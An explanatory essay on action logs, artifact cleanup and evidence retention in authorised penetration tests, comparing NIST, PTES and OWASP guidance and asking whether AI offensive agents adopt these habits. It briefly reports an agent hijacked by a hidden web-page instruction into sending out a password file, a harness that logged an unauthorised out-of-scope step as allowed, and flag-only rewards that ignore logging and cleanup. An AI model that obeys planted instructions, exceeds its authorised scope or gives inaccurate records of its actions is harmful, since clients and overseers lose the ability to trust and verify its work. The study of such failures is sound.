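# Record-keeping, cleanup and reporting in penetration tests, and whether AI agents can learn them as habits

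## Penetration tests, their standards and the AI agents that now run them

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. An organisation commissions it to find the system's weaknesses and to prove that an intruder could use them. Testers use the tools and techniques of real attackers. They look for machines and open services, compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities, and then try to break in, often by combining several small weaknesses to gain access that none would give alone. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides this work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with reporting running alongside the other three phases.

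A penetration test differs from a vulnerability scan in its attack phase, when testers exploit weaknesses that a scanner would only report as possible. They often do this on systems in daily use, which can break as a result. Scarfone and colleagues warn that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Once inside a machine, testers may also install more tools, add accounts or change settings. Anything a test leaves on a system is called an artifact, and someone has to know about it afterwards.

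### The client and the rules of engagement

The client is the organisation that orders the test and receives the report. It usually owns the target too. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, a chapter of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), lists the client and the target organisation as separate parties who each need emergency contacts. If a cloud provider or web host runs some of the systems, the testers need that company's permission too, because a client cannot consent on behalf of its suppliers. The chapter also tells testers to confirm who owns each address before they attack it, since a wrong address might belong to a hospital or a government agency.

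The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may attack, how, when, and what they must do with data and incidents. The template in the NIST guide has fields for the names of the testers, the hours of testing, the equipment and tools, the systems in scope and an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may touch. It also has fields for whether testers may create or modify files on the target, what must happen to those files at the end, and the criteria for halting the test, in case a procedure harms the network or a real attacker turns up. The test team leader and the client's senior management sign it. PTES separates "scope", which defines what the testers will attack, from "rules of engagement", which defines how, and requires a signed Permission to Test before testing starts.

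Signing the rules of engagement has a legal effect. An organisation's own policies normally prohibit breaking into systems, and Scarfone and colleagues describe the rules of engagement as the document that lifts this prohibition for the testers. An action outside the document lacks this authorisation, even if it is technically identical to one the document permits.

### Why an authorised attacker needs records

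A penetration test can look exactly like an intrusion to the people watching the target's network. The IT staff know about an overt test, but only upper management knows about a covert one, where the staff's reaction is part of what the client wants to learn. Radack notes in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST summary of the 2008 guide, that covert tests cost more and carry more risk but give a better picture of everyday security. A real attacker may strike during either kind of test. If the testers have logged their steps, the client can set aside the activity that matches the log and investigate the rest. The rules of engagement may already list the addresses of the testers' machines, but an address only identifies where traffic came from. Under PTES, testers who find traces of an earlier break-in save their logs, compute a hash of them (a short fingerprint that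 changes if anyone alters the file) and give them to the client.

Records also let testers undo the changes they make. Suppose a tester adds an administrator account to a file server to show that an intruder could keep access, then moves through a dozen other machines over the next week and a half. Without a written record, the account may remain, with a password known to someone outside the company. PTES's *Post Exploitation*, the chapter on what testers do after breaking in, therefore calls for a list of every change, with the ones testers reversed marked separately from the ones they could not reverse.

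A third use of the testers' log is to help them write the report, as Scarfone and colleagues point out. A finding is one reported weakness, with its evidence, risk and remedy, and the client's engineers need enough detail to reproduce the weakness.

Finally, a recording of what the testers did can help them answer accusations, as Scarfone and colleagues note. If a server fails during the week of the test and the client suspects the testers, the recording can help clear them, or it can confirm that they caused the failure. The Permission to Test that PTES describes frees the tester from liability for crashes but also commits the tester to take all due care to avoid them, and a log is the obvious way to show that care. A tester's own notes are good enough for remembering an account that needs deleting, but they are weaker evidence in a dispute about the tester's conduct, because the tester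 has an interest in what they contain.

### Three documents and what gives them force

NIST published its guide, Special Publication 800-115, in September 2008 to replace an earlier NIST guideline on network security testing. Its authors, Scarfone and colleagues, included two people from NIST and two from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. They wrote it for US federal agencies, chiefly for security staff, system administrators and their managers. Parts of it are now dated, since the appendices recommend testing toolkits on bootable CDs and one covers dialling blocks of telephone numbers to look for modems. The advice on records has lasted better because it depends much less on particular products.

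Practitioners created PTES. According to PTES's *FAQ*, it began early in 2009, when some of the founders discussed whether penetration testing, as the industry then sold it, had any value. About six people started it, and almost twenty came to the first meeting in person. The founders wanted businesses to be able to demand a minimum standard of work, and testing firms to know what it was. Kennedy (2011) announced the first public version, a mind map, in March 2011 in *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) Alpha Released*. The standard has seven main sections, from the first conversations with a client to the report. The front page of an unofficial copy on the documentation site Read the Docs, PTES's *The Penetration Testing Execution Standard*, describes the text as version 1.0, with version 2.0 to come "soon". That notice is not recent, since the footer of another page of the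 same copy, PTES's *Media* (2016), has a copyright date of 2016.

The third document is the *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that works on software security. Volunteers contribute to the guide through a public repository. The guide is for web developers and security professionals, and most of it consists of individual tests for web applications, each with its own identifier. Version 4.2 is the current numbered release, and OWASP is publishing drafts of version 5.0 as it develops them.

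None of the three documents is law. Scarfone and colleagues wrote the NIST guide for federal agencies and state that other organisations may use it voluntarily. OWASP's *Reporting*, the WSTG chapter on the final report, describes its contents as "only suggestions" and warns against treating them as strict rules. PTES uses the firmest language, with "must" where the NIST guide mostly has "should", but no government agency backs it. Its heading for the logging and cleanup duties presents them as guidelines for rules to establish with the client. They bind a tester once the client and the testing firm write them into a contract or the rules of engagement.

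The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 requires US agencies to test their security at least once a year, and some companies commission tests because the payment card industry's security standard requires them. These requirements do not by themselves oblige testers to keep a particular kind of log. The agency's own policy or its agreement with the testers still has to specify that.

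The table compares the documents on five duties. The action log is the tester's record of what it did, when, to which system and why. Evidence is the material that supports a finding, and cleanup means removing artifacts and restoring settings.

| Duty | Scarfone and colleagues (NIST) | PTES | OWASP (reporting chapter only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Stated: step-by-step record of the testers' activities | Stated for compromised systems: actions and times, appended to the report | Absent: an optional checklist of tests comes closest |
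| Evidence | Partly stated: store tool results, weed out false positives | Stated: encrypt data, mask sensitive details, prove access without taking protected data | Stated: how to exploit the weakness, with images and tool output |
| Cleanup | Partly stated: remove installed tools and their files, close test accounts | Stated: restore settings where possible, hand over the change list | Absent |
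| Data destruction | Stated: sanitise systems, paper and media | Stated: destroy data after the client accepts the report, with proof | Absent |
| Report | Stated: weaknesses and recommended remedies | Stated: one of the seven main sections | Stated: a full outline, from summary to appendices |

The last column shows that OWASP's reporting chapter contains nothing on cleanup. The rest of the WSTG may still cover it, because this chapter is only about the document testers write after the attack, and an instruction to remove an uploaded test file, for example, would more naturally appear beside the test that uploads it. But someone who learned penetration testing from this chapter alone could write a well-organised report without ever learning about change lists.

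In the NIST guide, Scarfone and colleagues want a record of the testers' activities throughout the test. PTES requires records only once a system has been compromised, so testers could leave hours of scanning and failed attempts unrecorded and still comply. PTES is broader on cleanup, where it covers every modification, while the NIST guide covers specific leftovers and leaves the general question of files to the rules of engagement.

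### How an offensive agent works and learns

An offensive agent is an AI system that plans and carries out attack steps with software tools. It is built around a language model, which by itself can only produce text. Early systems could not run the tools themselves. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that PentestGPT, one of the first, could reason about an attack but needed a person to type the commands and report the results.

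Later systems replace that person with a harness, software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. The harness gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a port scanner, which finds the network services that a machine offers. The model issues a command and uses the output to choose the next one, until the agent finishes or the harness stops it. Some systems add a memory for long engagements or divide the work among several agents.

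Every command passes through the harness, so the harness can automatically store all of them with their outputs in a record called an execution trace. A trace differs from an action log as a security camera's footage differs from a guard's notebook. Even a complete trace can leave out why the agent did something, or which of its changes it meant to reverse later.

Research on these agents has grown quickly. He and colleagues collected 81 papers, of which 2 date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from the first half of 2026. Most of the general-purpose systems in their overview ran in simulated laboratories or on practice platforms. Nobody relies on these environments after the test, so a leftover account harms no one, and there is no client to receive a change list.

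Developers commonly train such agents in two ways, beyond the underlying model's general training. One is imitation, in which the developer collects demonstrations, which may be recorded runs or written accounts by human experts, and trains the model to reproduce each step from the steps before it. Cipher, one of the systems in the survey, learned from 300 write-ups of machines on Hack The Box, a practice platform, and with 7 billion parameters it matched a general model of 70 billion. An agent trained this way can learn only what the demonstrations contain, so if the experts logged their work and cleaned up but left those steps out of their accounts, the agent cannot learn them from those accounts.

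The other way is reinforcement learning, which rewards success. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Capture-the-flag exercises suit this method because the organisers hide a secret string, called a flag, in a practice target, and a program can instantly check whether the model has submitted the right one. He and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and credit it with letting agents find attack strategies that no one had documented. They also observe that benchmarks still mostly measure only success or failure, although some give partial credit for intermediate steps.

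When the reward depends only on the flag, an agent that keeps a log and deletes the account it created earns no more than one that does neither, provided both runs end with the correct string. If logging and cleanup use up part of a fixed allowance of steps, the reward could even favour the agent that skips them. He and colleagues count reporting among the phases of a complete penetration test, but a flag does not measure it.

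### Records as a habit

A contract, a client who has to accept the report and the possibility of a dispute all give a human tester external reasons to keep records. PTES also states that testers are personally responsible if they break the law of the country where a server is located. An AI agent doesn't sign contracts, and these obligations fall on the people and firms that operate it. They can instruct the agent to keep a log or build a harness that records everything. They can also hope that training has made record-keeping a habit.

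Only the last of these is a habit, which is behaviour that an agent shows when nobody has instructed it to and no reward in that run depends on it. An agent that writes a log because its instructions demand one doesn't meet this definition, and an agent that writes one during a training run that awards points for logs may be doing so for the points. A run can show a logging habit if the agent receives a target and a goal but no instructions about records and no reward for keeping them. Earlier training may well have rewarded logging, because the definition excludes only instructions and rewards in the run being observed.

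The question is whether an offensive agent trained on standards, write-ups and recorded runs would, without a prompt, keep an action log, reverse its changes and report what it could not reverse. Its records would also have to pass reconciliation, a line-by-line comparison with a record that the agent did not write. A fluent log that omits the command that broke the server would fail. The standards can establish what careful human testers owe their clients, but not how a model behaves after reading them. Evidence of that has to come from observing agents at work. Where nobody has run the experiment, training results from other domains can support an inference, though an uncertain one because those results may not transfer.

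## Keeping a timestamped record of every action

### What an entry has to contain

The NIST guide covers the testers' log in two passages that ask for slightly different details. In the first, on the risk that a test disrupts the client's operations, Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to record every test with a timestamp, the type of test, the tool, the commands, the IP address of the testing equipment and other such details. They also recommend a script that captures all commands and keystrokes.

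The second passage, on data collection, sets a minimum for a log that testers keep by hand. Each entry needs seven fields: date and time, the tester's name, the testing machine, the target machine, the tool, the command, and comments. Testers identify the two machines by IP address or MAC address (the hardware identifier of a network card). Unlike the first list, this one includes the tester and the target but omits the type of test, which testers can note under comments to satisfy both lists.

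The tester's name in an entry is most useful when the client's systems can distinguish between testers. Scarfone and colleagues therefore advise organisations that create administrator accounts for a test to give each tester a separate account and to prohibit sharing.

In PTES's list for compromised systems, each entry needs only the action and the time period in which it took place. A period is more informative than a single time when a tool runs for long. If a password-guessing tool runs from 02:10 to 02:50 but the log records only the start, a client whose application failed at 02:24 cannot tell whether the tool was still running.

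The list goes into the report, so every client receives it, including those who never dispute anything. PTES also prohibits readable passwords in the report, and a command that creates an account often contains the new password, so testers have to mask it in the appendix.

PTES requires testers who find traces of an earlier intruder to give the client their hashed logs. Months later, an investigator can use the hash to check that the file hasn't changed since the testers handed it over. The hash doesn't help detect mistakes that were already in the log, or edits a tester made before computing the hash.

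### Ways of capturing actions

Scarfone and colleagues describe several ways to produce these records. One is a keystroke logger on the tester's machine, which shows the client exactly what the tester typed, when, and on which machine. It misses mouse clicks and some other actions, which is a serious gap for anyone who tests a web application through a browser. It also records only input, so if the tester presses the up-arrow key to repeat an earlier command, the log shows an arrow and the reader has to work out which command ran.

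Terminal recordings include the output as well. *Intro to Web App Security Testing* (James, 2020), written for the security firm TrustedSec, starts with a client's email asking whether anyone was testing when an application went down at 2:24 in the morning. Many testers would answer from a recording in which the terminal prints the time beside each prompt. James points out that this time is misleading, because the prompt appears when the previous command finishes. If a command ends at 10:01 and the tester then works in a browser until 14:00 before typing the next one, the recording will date that next command 10:01. James's solution is to timestamp every line as the terminal prints it.

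For browser work, testers use a proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the application and can store each request and response. James describes three ways to lose this record with one popular logging extension. The entries disappear if the tester closes the proxy without exporting them. Once, a password spray, which tries a few passwords against many accounts, overwrote James's earlier entries because the log had a low size limit. At other times, James set the extension to log only systems in scope but forgot to add the client's systems to the scope list, so it stored nothing. Even with a correct list, this filter discards any request outside the scope, which is probably the request the client would most want to know about.

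Attack tools often keep their own logs. Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for controlling compromised machines, logs a hash of each file a tester uploads. If the client later finds a suspicious file, the team can compare hashes to establish whether the file was theirs. The amount of detail in these logs varies. The audit log of Sliver, a similar tool, may show that an operator opened an interactive shell on a machine but not what they typed there, according to *Audit Log*, a page of third-party notes on Sliver.

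Scarfone and colleagues also recommend that a team start each test from a baseline image, a standard copy of its operating system and tools. The image should log the testers' commands automatically. Testers then can't forget to turn logging on, but the log will still have the gaps of the logging method the team chose.

The remaining option is to write the log by hand, which Scarfone and colleagues call time-consuming and open to error. SpecterOps, a security firm that runs simulated attacks for clients, reports the same problems in *Updates to Ghostwriter* (2020). Its operators used to enter every action into a shared web spreadsheet, which was tedious, distracted them from the operation, and at worst led to inconsistent logs. Most of their commands already went through control software that kept its own logs, so much of this work duplicated existing records.

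SpecterOps uses an operator log in Ghostwriter, its software for managing engagements. The control software sends each command to the log automatically, and operators then add context. They write entries by hand for work in a browser, tools without a connection to Ghostwriter, attempts to deceive staff, and questions from the client about whether the operators caused some activity. SpecterOps' *oplog_create*, a reference page for one of the connections to Ghostwriter, lists fields similar to NIST's seven, but with separate start and end times.

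The current version of Ghostwriter ties the log more closely to the evidence. SpecterOps' *Ghostwriter v6.3.0 and CLI v1.0.0* (2026) describes how operators can attach screenshots and one terminal recording to each log entry. Ghostwriter extracts the text of the recording, so a reviewer can search for a command that nobody copied into the entry. It can also turn tagged entries into an outline for the report. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't measure how complete the resulting logs are. It does show that a team that runs such operations professionally has settled on having software record the commands while people explain them.

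### A worked engagement

In the invented engagement below, a tester named R. Okafor attacks two Windows machines at a wholesaler: WEB-01, a web server, and FILE-02, a file server. The rules of engagement allow Okafor to create files, accounts and scheduled tasks on both, and to change settings the client does not consider critical. Over one morning, Okafor's work leads to six changes: two uploaded files, one new account, one altered setting, one scheduled task, and one temporary file that a tool writes automatically.

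This is an excerpt from Okafor's log for 10 March 2026, with times in UTC and some commands shortened.

| Date and time | Tester | Testing machine | Target | Tool | Command | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March, 10:04 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.15 (WEB-01) | Browser | Upload `status.aspx` through the product-image form | Password-protected page that runs commands. Shows that the form accepts programs. |
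| 10 March, 10:19 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.31 (FILE-02) | smbclient | Log in as `websvc` | Refused. Password came from a settings file on WEB-01. |
| 10 March, 10:23 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.31 (FILE-02) | smbclient | Log in as `backup` | Worked. Password came from the same file. |
| 10 March, 10:31 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.31 (FILE-02) | smbclient | `put inv.exe` | Inventory tool, saved in `C:\Temp`. |
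| 10 March, 10:34 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.31 (FILE-02) | inv.exe | `inv.exe --accounts --shares` | Lists accounts and shared folders. Read-only. |
| 10 March, 10:52 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.31 (FILE-02) | net | `net user pt_okafor [masked] /add` | Test account, to show that an intruder could keep access. |
| 10 March, 11:06 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.31 (FILE-02) | reg | `reg add` (remote desktop setting) | Turned remote desktop on. It was off before. |
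| 10 March, 11:40 | R. Okafor | 10.9.0.5 | 10.2.0.15 (WEB-01) | schtasks | `schtasks /create /tn pt_check` | Hourly task that restores access after a restart. |

Five of the six changes have an entry. The entry for 11:06 also gives the setting's old value. None of the seven fields specifically requires this, but Okafor will need it to restore the setting.

The sixth change happened at 10:34, when the inventory tool saved its working data, including a list of account names, in a temporary file on FILE-02. Okafor believed that the tool only read information, and so wrote "Read-only" in the log. All seven fields of that entry are complete and the command is correct, but the log doesn't mention the file. A keystroke logger would have missed the file too, and so would a terminal recording unless the tool printed the file's location.

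Okafor could have found out by first running the tool on a spare machine and comparing the files before and after. Scarfone and colleagues tell teams to evaluate each tool before using it, mainly to check that it contains no malicious code, and the same trial could include a check for leftovers. Without that check, Okafor will finish the test with a list of five things to undo.

### What an execution trace records about an agent

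If an offensive agent carries out the same engagement, the execution trace supplies most of NIST's seven fields, so recording them no longer depends on anyone's diligence. The table shows what a typical harness could fill in without the agent's help.

| NIST field | Does the trace supply it? |
|---|---|
| Date and time | Yes, from the harness's clock, for both start and end |
| Tester | Partly: the model and the run, but not the person responsible |
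| Testing machine | Yes |
| Target | Usually, from the command, but less clearly when the agent works through another machine |
| Tool | Yes for tools that the harness starts, but not for programs that those tools start |
| Command | Yes |
| Comments | Output and errors, but not the purpose, the authority for the step or unreported side effects |

A trace can also contain more than NIST asks for. Caldera's *Operation Results*, a documentation page for a tool that automates simulated attacks, lists each command's output, error messages and exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. In the invented engagement, the inventory tool would have returned the code for success, because writing a temporary file was part of its job.

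The first gap is the purpose of each action. Many agents write out some reasoning before a command, and a harness can store it, but this reasoning is the agent's own account and may be vague or missing. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) argues that the harness should keep a structured record of each action, because prose logs lose details and are easy to reorder. Each record in this design has a timestamp and names the agent, action, target, tool and result, much like NIST's log. It also has a field for the hypothesis the agent was testing, so the purpose isn't left to the comments.

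NIST's seven fields also omit the authority for each step. Scarfone and colleagues state that human testers normally need written permission to depart from the agreed plan, but the minimum log has no field for that permission. In dos Santos's design, each record contains the harness's decision to allow or refuse the action and the digital token that authorises the engagement. The software's automated tests check that refusals are logged too.

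Such a field is only as reliable as the check behind it. When dos Santos tried the harness on a main target outside the authorised scope, the harness ran its reconnaissance anyway and logged the start of the engagement as allowed. The log therefore contained an approval for a step that nobody had authorised. dos Santos reports this and lists it as the first thing to fix.

The same design links the records so that later tampering can be detected. Each record r<sub>i</sub> receives a hash h<sub>i</sub> = H(r<sub>i</sub> ‖ h<sub>i−1</sub>), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the record to the previous hash. Changing, removing or reordering an earlier record breaks every link after it. The chain protects each entry soon after the harness writes it, whereas PTES's single hash protects a log only from the moment of hashing. Someone who controls the whole file can still recompute the chain.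 To prevent this, the harness would have to store some of the hashes elsewhere, which the version that dos Santos tested could not yet do.

Few agents seem to have anything comparable. Dos Santos compared the harness with four other systems, PentestGPT, Cochise, MAPTA and PentestJudge, and found no tamper-evident action log described in any of them. The comparison is limited because dos Santos built the fifth system, classified the systems alone and worked largely from papers, which could omit features that exist in the code. The one archived attack run of dos Santos's own system also lacks an audit log, because it predates that feature. *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) independently concludes that such systems largely lack robust ways of tracing actions.

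Side effects and background work are harder to capture than purpose or authority, because the harness may never detect them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in software-development agents. An application-level record shows that the agent asked to run a script, but not what the script's own processes then did. Recording at the operating-system level captures the files opened and programs started, without showing what they were for. Its tool collects both kinds of record by reading the traffic between the agent and its language model and monitoring the operating system. It matches them by tracing which process started which, looking for events within a fraction of a second of a model's reply, and searching for file names or commands that appear in both.

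Zheng and colleagues tested the tool on an agent that followed a hidden instruction in a web page and sent a password file to an outside server. The tool captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and showed the whole sequence from the web page to the theft. When six agents worked together, it recorded 3,153 merged events, including delays caused by agents blocking each other's access to files. It slowed the agents by about 3 percent on average. In a harness that delegates work to sub-agents, this kind of monitoring could show which process issued a command.

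It would not have found the temporary file on FILE-02, because the tool monitors only the machine it runs on. Many side effects of a penetration test occur on the client's machines. To record those, testers would have to install monitoring software there, which is itself a change that needs permission, or ask the client for the server's logs. In software development, by contrast, an agent often changes only the machine it is working on.

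Length is another problem. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), the execution logs of automated penetration tests often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of lines per session, and each framework uses its own format. Someone who wants to know why an account exists on FILE-02 could search for its name, but finding out everything the agent changed would take a lot of reading. An accurate action log of a few dozen entries answers that question quickly. The execution log is the better source for exact commands and times, and an overseer can use it to check the agent's action log.

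### How failures appear in a log

Late entries often have times that are suspiciously close together or tidy. If Okafor had logged the account, the setting and the scheduled task at the end of the day, the log might show them at 17:30, 17:31 and 17:33, hours after the changes. According to SpecterOps's documentation, a new manual entry in Ghostwriter starts with the current time, so an operator who writes it late has to remember to correct it. A late entry does little harm if it gives both the time of the action and the time of writing.

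Reconstructing a log afterwards is also difficult for an agent because a language model has no direct sense of how much time has passed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long they had taken over tasks they had just completed. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8 seconds, and 30 seconds for longer work with software tools that took 10 minutes. These are older models, and the experiment asked for durations instead of log entries. However, the likely cause is that a model's input doesn't show elapsed time unless the surrounding software adds it, which applies more generally. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports a related weakness in the 18 models it tested, which often failed to allow for time passing between messages when deciding whether to use a tool again. The harness should therefore timestamp each log entry,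 because an agent that fills in times from memory is likely to invent them.

When clocks disagree, log entries can each look plausible but appear in the wrong order. Suppose that FILE-02's clock runs four minutes fast. Its file-sharing service fails at 10:50, but the server logs the failure at 10:54. Okafor created the account at 10:52, so in the combined logs the service appears to fail two minutes after the tester's command, when it actually failed two minutes before. The account's creation time reveals the error, because the server records it as 10:56 and Okafor's log records it as 10:52. Testers can avoid the confusion by logging in UTC and noting at the start how far each target's clock differs from their own. An agent's harness needs the same correction, because its timestamps come from its own machine.

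Merging steps in a log hides the number of changes. "10:52 to 11:40, set up continued access on both servers" accurately describes Okafor's last three entries, but it leaves out the account, the setting and the scheduled task, so whoever cleans up may look for only one thing. Agents can merge steps in the trace as well as in the log. If an agent writes the three commands into one script and runs it, the harness records a single action. The script's text may be in the trace, but a program that counts actions or looks for commands that create accounts could easily miss the changes the script made.

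Failed attempts belong in the log too, although they are the easiest to justify leaving out because they seem to leave no trace. FILE-02 recorded a refused login at 10:19. If Okafor had logged only the successful login four minutes later, the client's staff would have found an attempt on their file server that matched nothing in the testers' log, and might have spent the afternoon looking for an intruder. Okafor could have omitted the refused login and still complied with PTES, because nobody had yet compromised FILE-02.

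An agent could leave many more attempts unlogged. Zheng and colleagues observed a research agent that called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error and kept repeating the same call. An offensive agent that got stuck this way on a login page could lock an employee out of an account, and if the log recorded only "login failed", the client could not tell how many attempts had caused the lockout.

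## Removing artifacts without destroying evidence

### The order of cleanup

When the attack is over, testers use their record of changes to put the client's systems back as they were. PTES lists four steps for a compromised machine:

1. Remove all executables, scripts and temporary files, if possible with a secure deletion tool, which overwrites a file's contents so that nobody can recover them.
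2. Return system settings and application configuration to their original values.
3. Remove backdoors and rootkits, which are programs that let the testers back in or hide their presence.
4. Remove any accounts the testers created to connect to the machine.

The testers then give the client the change list so the client can check that they undid everything properly. The list separates reversed changes from unreversed ones, so the client can find the few that still need work without rechecking them all.

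PTES doesn't require this order, but deleting the accounts last is sensible, because testers who first delete the account they log in with may be unable to reach the remaining files. Settings can often be restored much earlier. The same chapter tells testers to restore a setting once the change has served its purpose, so a remote-access service needed for twenty minutes shouldn't stay open throughout a two-week test.

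Under PTES, testers need the client's written consent before they install any means of access whose removal may cause downtime. They therefore have to work out how to remove a means of access before installing it.

Scarfone and colleagues cover some files and accounts that a tester's change list could miss. Testers who install tools on a client's machine should remove the tools and any files the tools generated. The client should disable or delete the administrator accounts it created for individual testers. Because the client set up these accounts before the test, they may not be on the testers' list, so someone on the client's staff has to remember them.

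Testers also need to clean their own equipment, because it holds the client's data. Scarfone and colleagues describe four levels of treatment. Disposal means throwing the material away without further precautions, and is suitable only for nonconfidential material. Clearing protects data against recovery software, which deleting files does not do. Purging protects data against a laboratory with specialised equipment. Destruction means physically wrecking the medium, for example by shredding or melting it. The client's policy or the rules of engagement can specify which level applies.

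The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the payment card industry's security standard. Its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) divides the work differently, with the tester disclosing every account made for the test and the client removing them. The guidance also mentions leftovers that PTES's four steps omit, such as database entries that testers added or modified. In one of its example engagements, an online clothing retailer wants to know at the end of each day which accounts the tester created and which test orders went through. If a test order reaches the warehouse, deleting its database row may not be enough, since someone may already have packed the parcel.

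### When cleanup looks like concealment

Deleting one's own file and deleting the evidence of an intrusion can be the same operation. In the worked engagement, R. Okafor used an upload form on the web server WEB-01 to install a page that runs commands. An intruder who found the same form could have left a similar page and later deleted it with the same command. Okafor's deletion is cleanup because the client has authorised it, Okafor discloses it, and the server's logs still show that the page existed.

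For this reason, PTES treats logs differently from files. Testers may not remove, clear or modify any logs unless the contract specifically authorises it, and even then they must back up the logs first. A client might allow this to test whether its staff would notice an intruder erasing traces, and the backup preserves the record.

Clearing a log can also put the client in breach of its obligations. WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months* reproduces a payment card requirement to keep audit logs for at least a year, with the most recent three months immediately available. If a tester wiped a retailer's server log, the retailer could no longer meet that requirement.

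Following PTES's advice on secure deletion can destroy evidence of a real break-in. Suppose Okafor finds a second page on WEB-01, takes it for a forgotten upload and securely deletes it. If an intruder put it there, the best evidence of the break-in is now unrecoverable. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers who discover an adversary to report it immediately, and they recommend that testers stop testing the systems involved. Cleanup on those systems should wait as well, because it changes the disks that investigators will want to examine.

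A tester can combine the requirements in these documents into five questions for deciding whether to delete an item, though none of the documents contains a single rule for this.

| Question | How to answer it | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers create it? | Compare its hash, name and creation time with the action log | Leave it alone and tell the client |
| Is it on the change list? | Look it up | Establish where it came from and add it before deleting it |
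| Has the client authorised its deletion? | Check the rules of engagement | Ask, and list the item as unreversed in the meantime |
| Is there a copy? | Check the testers' encrypted storage | Make one, or keep a hash and a description if the contents are too sensitive |
| Has someone verified the removal? | Inspect the machine again, preferably with a second person | Keep the item marked as unreversed |

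Testers should delete an item only if the first four answers are yes, and mark it as reversed only after verifying the removal. For a changed setting, the "copy" is the old value, which testers have to save before making the change because the change overwrites it.

Under the same rule, the server's log entries stay. After Okafor deletes the test account on the file server FILE-02, the server's log will still show the account's creation and should also show its deletion. Those entries describe Okafor's actions, but they belong to the client, whose system wrote them.

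### Destroying data and keeping an audit trail

Once the client accepts the final report, PTES requires testers to destroy all the data they gathered and give the client proof that they did. Scarfone and colleagues want testers to store at least the test plan and rules of engagement, documentation of the systems, tool results and other findings, the report and the corrective action plan. These records form an audit trail. An organisation that keeps them over several years can calculate, for example, its average time to fix a weakness, which it couldn't do if every party destroyed everything when the report was accepted.

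Under PTES, the report already contains the testers' list of actions, so the client still has a copy after the testers destroy theirs. This reduces the conflict between cleanup and keeping evidence. But if the client blames the testers for a server failure six months later, the testers will have no copy of their own to compare with the client's version. The minimum list from Scarfone and colleagues also omits the testers' activity log, although the same chapter says that the log provides an audit trail.

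In 2015, the PCI Security Standards Council noted that its standard had no requirement about retaining the evidence testers collect, such as screenshots, raw tool output, recordings, and files copied from the target. It recommended that testers keep this evidence for a period that takes account of the law and provide it when the client asks. But testers should collect as little card data as possible, preferably not store it, and securely wipe any they did store when the engagement ends.

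Version 4 of the payment card standard, as Cloudaware reproduces it, requires organisations to keep the results of penetration tests and of the resulting repairs for at least 12 months. The word "results" may not cover every underlying screenshot and tool output. SECURITM's *Requirement 11.4*, another copy of the requirement, refers readers to the Council's guidance for details.

A contract can reconcile these rules by setting a separate retention period for each kind of material. The periods below are one possible set for a client that handles card payments.

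| Material | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Card data | Nobody | Testers wipe it when testing ends |
| Passwords, personal files and other client data | Testers, encrypted | Until the client accepts the report |
| Evidence for the findings, with sensitive details masked | Testers and client | 12 months, or until the retest if that is later |
| Action log, change list and proof of destruction | Testers and client | As long as either side could bring a claim |

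The contract should define "data gathered" so that it excludes the action log, which the testers wrote themselves. Passwords in the log need masking because the log will outlast the data. Scarfone and colleagues also mention clients who prohibit outside testers from any access to test data after the testers submit the report. For those clients, they recommend that a qualified person on the client's side verify the sanitisation. The contract could then let the tester keep only a hash of the log, which can be used to check the client's copy in a dispute.

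### Cleaning up the worked engagement

Okafor starts with the scheduled task on WEB-01. PTES lists files before means of access, but this task runs every hour to restore access, so another run could undo part of the cleanup. Okafor then deletes the uploaded page and confirms that its address returns an error. On FILE-02, Okafor deletes the inventory tool and the test account and checks that both are gone. These are four of the six changes.

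The remote desktop setting is harder to restore because Okafor changed a Windows policy value without saving what was there before. The log entry for 11:06 reads "It was off before", which describes how the server behaved but not how the policy was set. Remote desktop could have been off because the policy prohibited it, or because there was no policy value and the server's own setting was off.

If Okafor writes an explicit "off" where there was no value, an administrator who later tries to turn on remote desktop in the server's own settings will find that it has no effect. Deleting the value when it used to be an explicit "off" would let people turn on a service that the company had prohibited. Okafor picks the explicit "off", which is safer, and lists the setting as unrestored. The client may be able to find the original in a backup.

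| Change | Machine | In the action log? | State after cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pt_check` scheduled task | WEB-01 | Yes | Removed |
| `status.aspx` | WEB-01 | Yes | Removed |
| `inv.exe` | FILE-02 | Yes | Removed |
| `pt_okafor` account | FILE-02 | Yes | Removed |
| Remote desktop setting | FILE-02 | Yes | Off, but the original value is unknown |
| Temporary file written by `inv.exe` | FILE-02 | No | Still there |

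Two simple ratios describe the outcome:

- Log completeness = changes logged ÷ changes made = 5/6, or about 83 percent.
- Cleanup completeness = changes reversed ÷ changes made = 4/6, or about 67 percent.

Okafor could not have calculated either figure from the log, because it lists only five of the six changes. Judged by those five, the log would appear complete and the cleanup rate would be 4/5, or 80 percent. Information about the sixth change has to come from another source.

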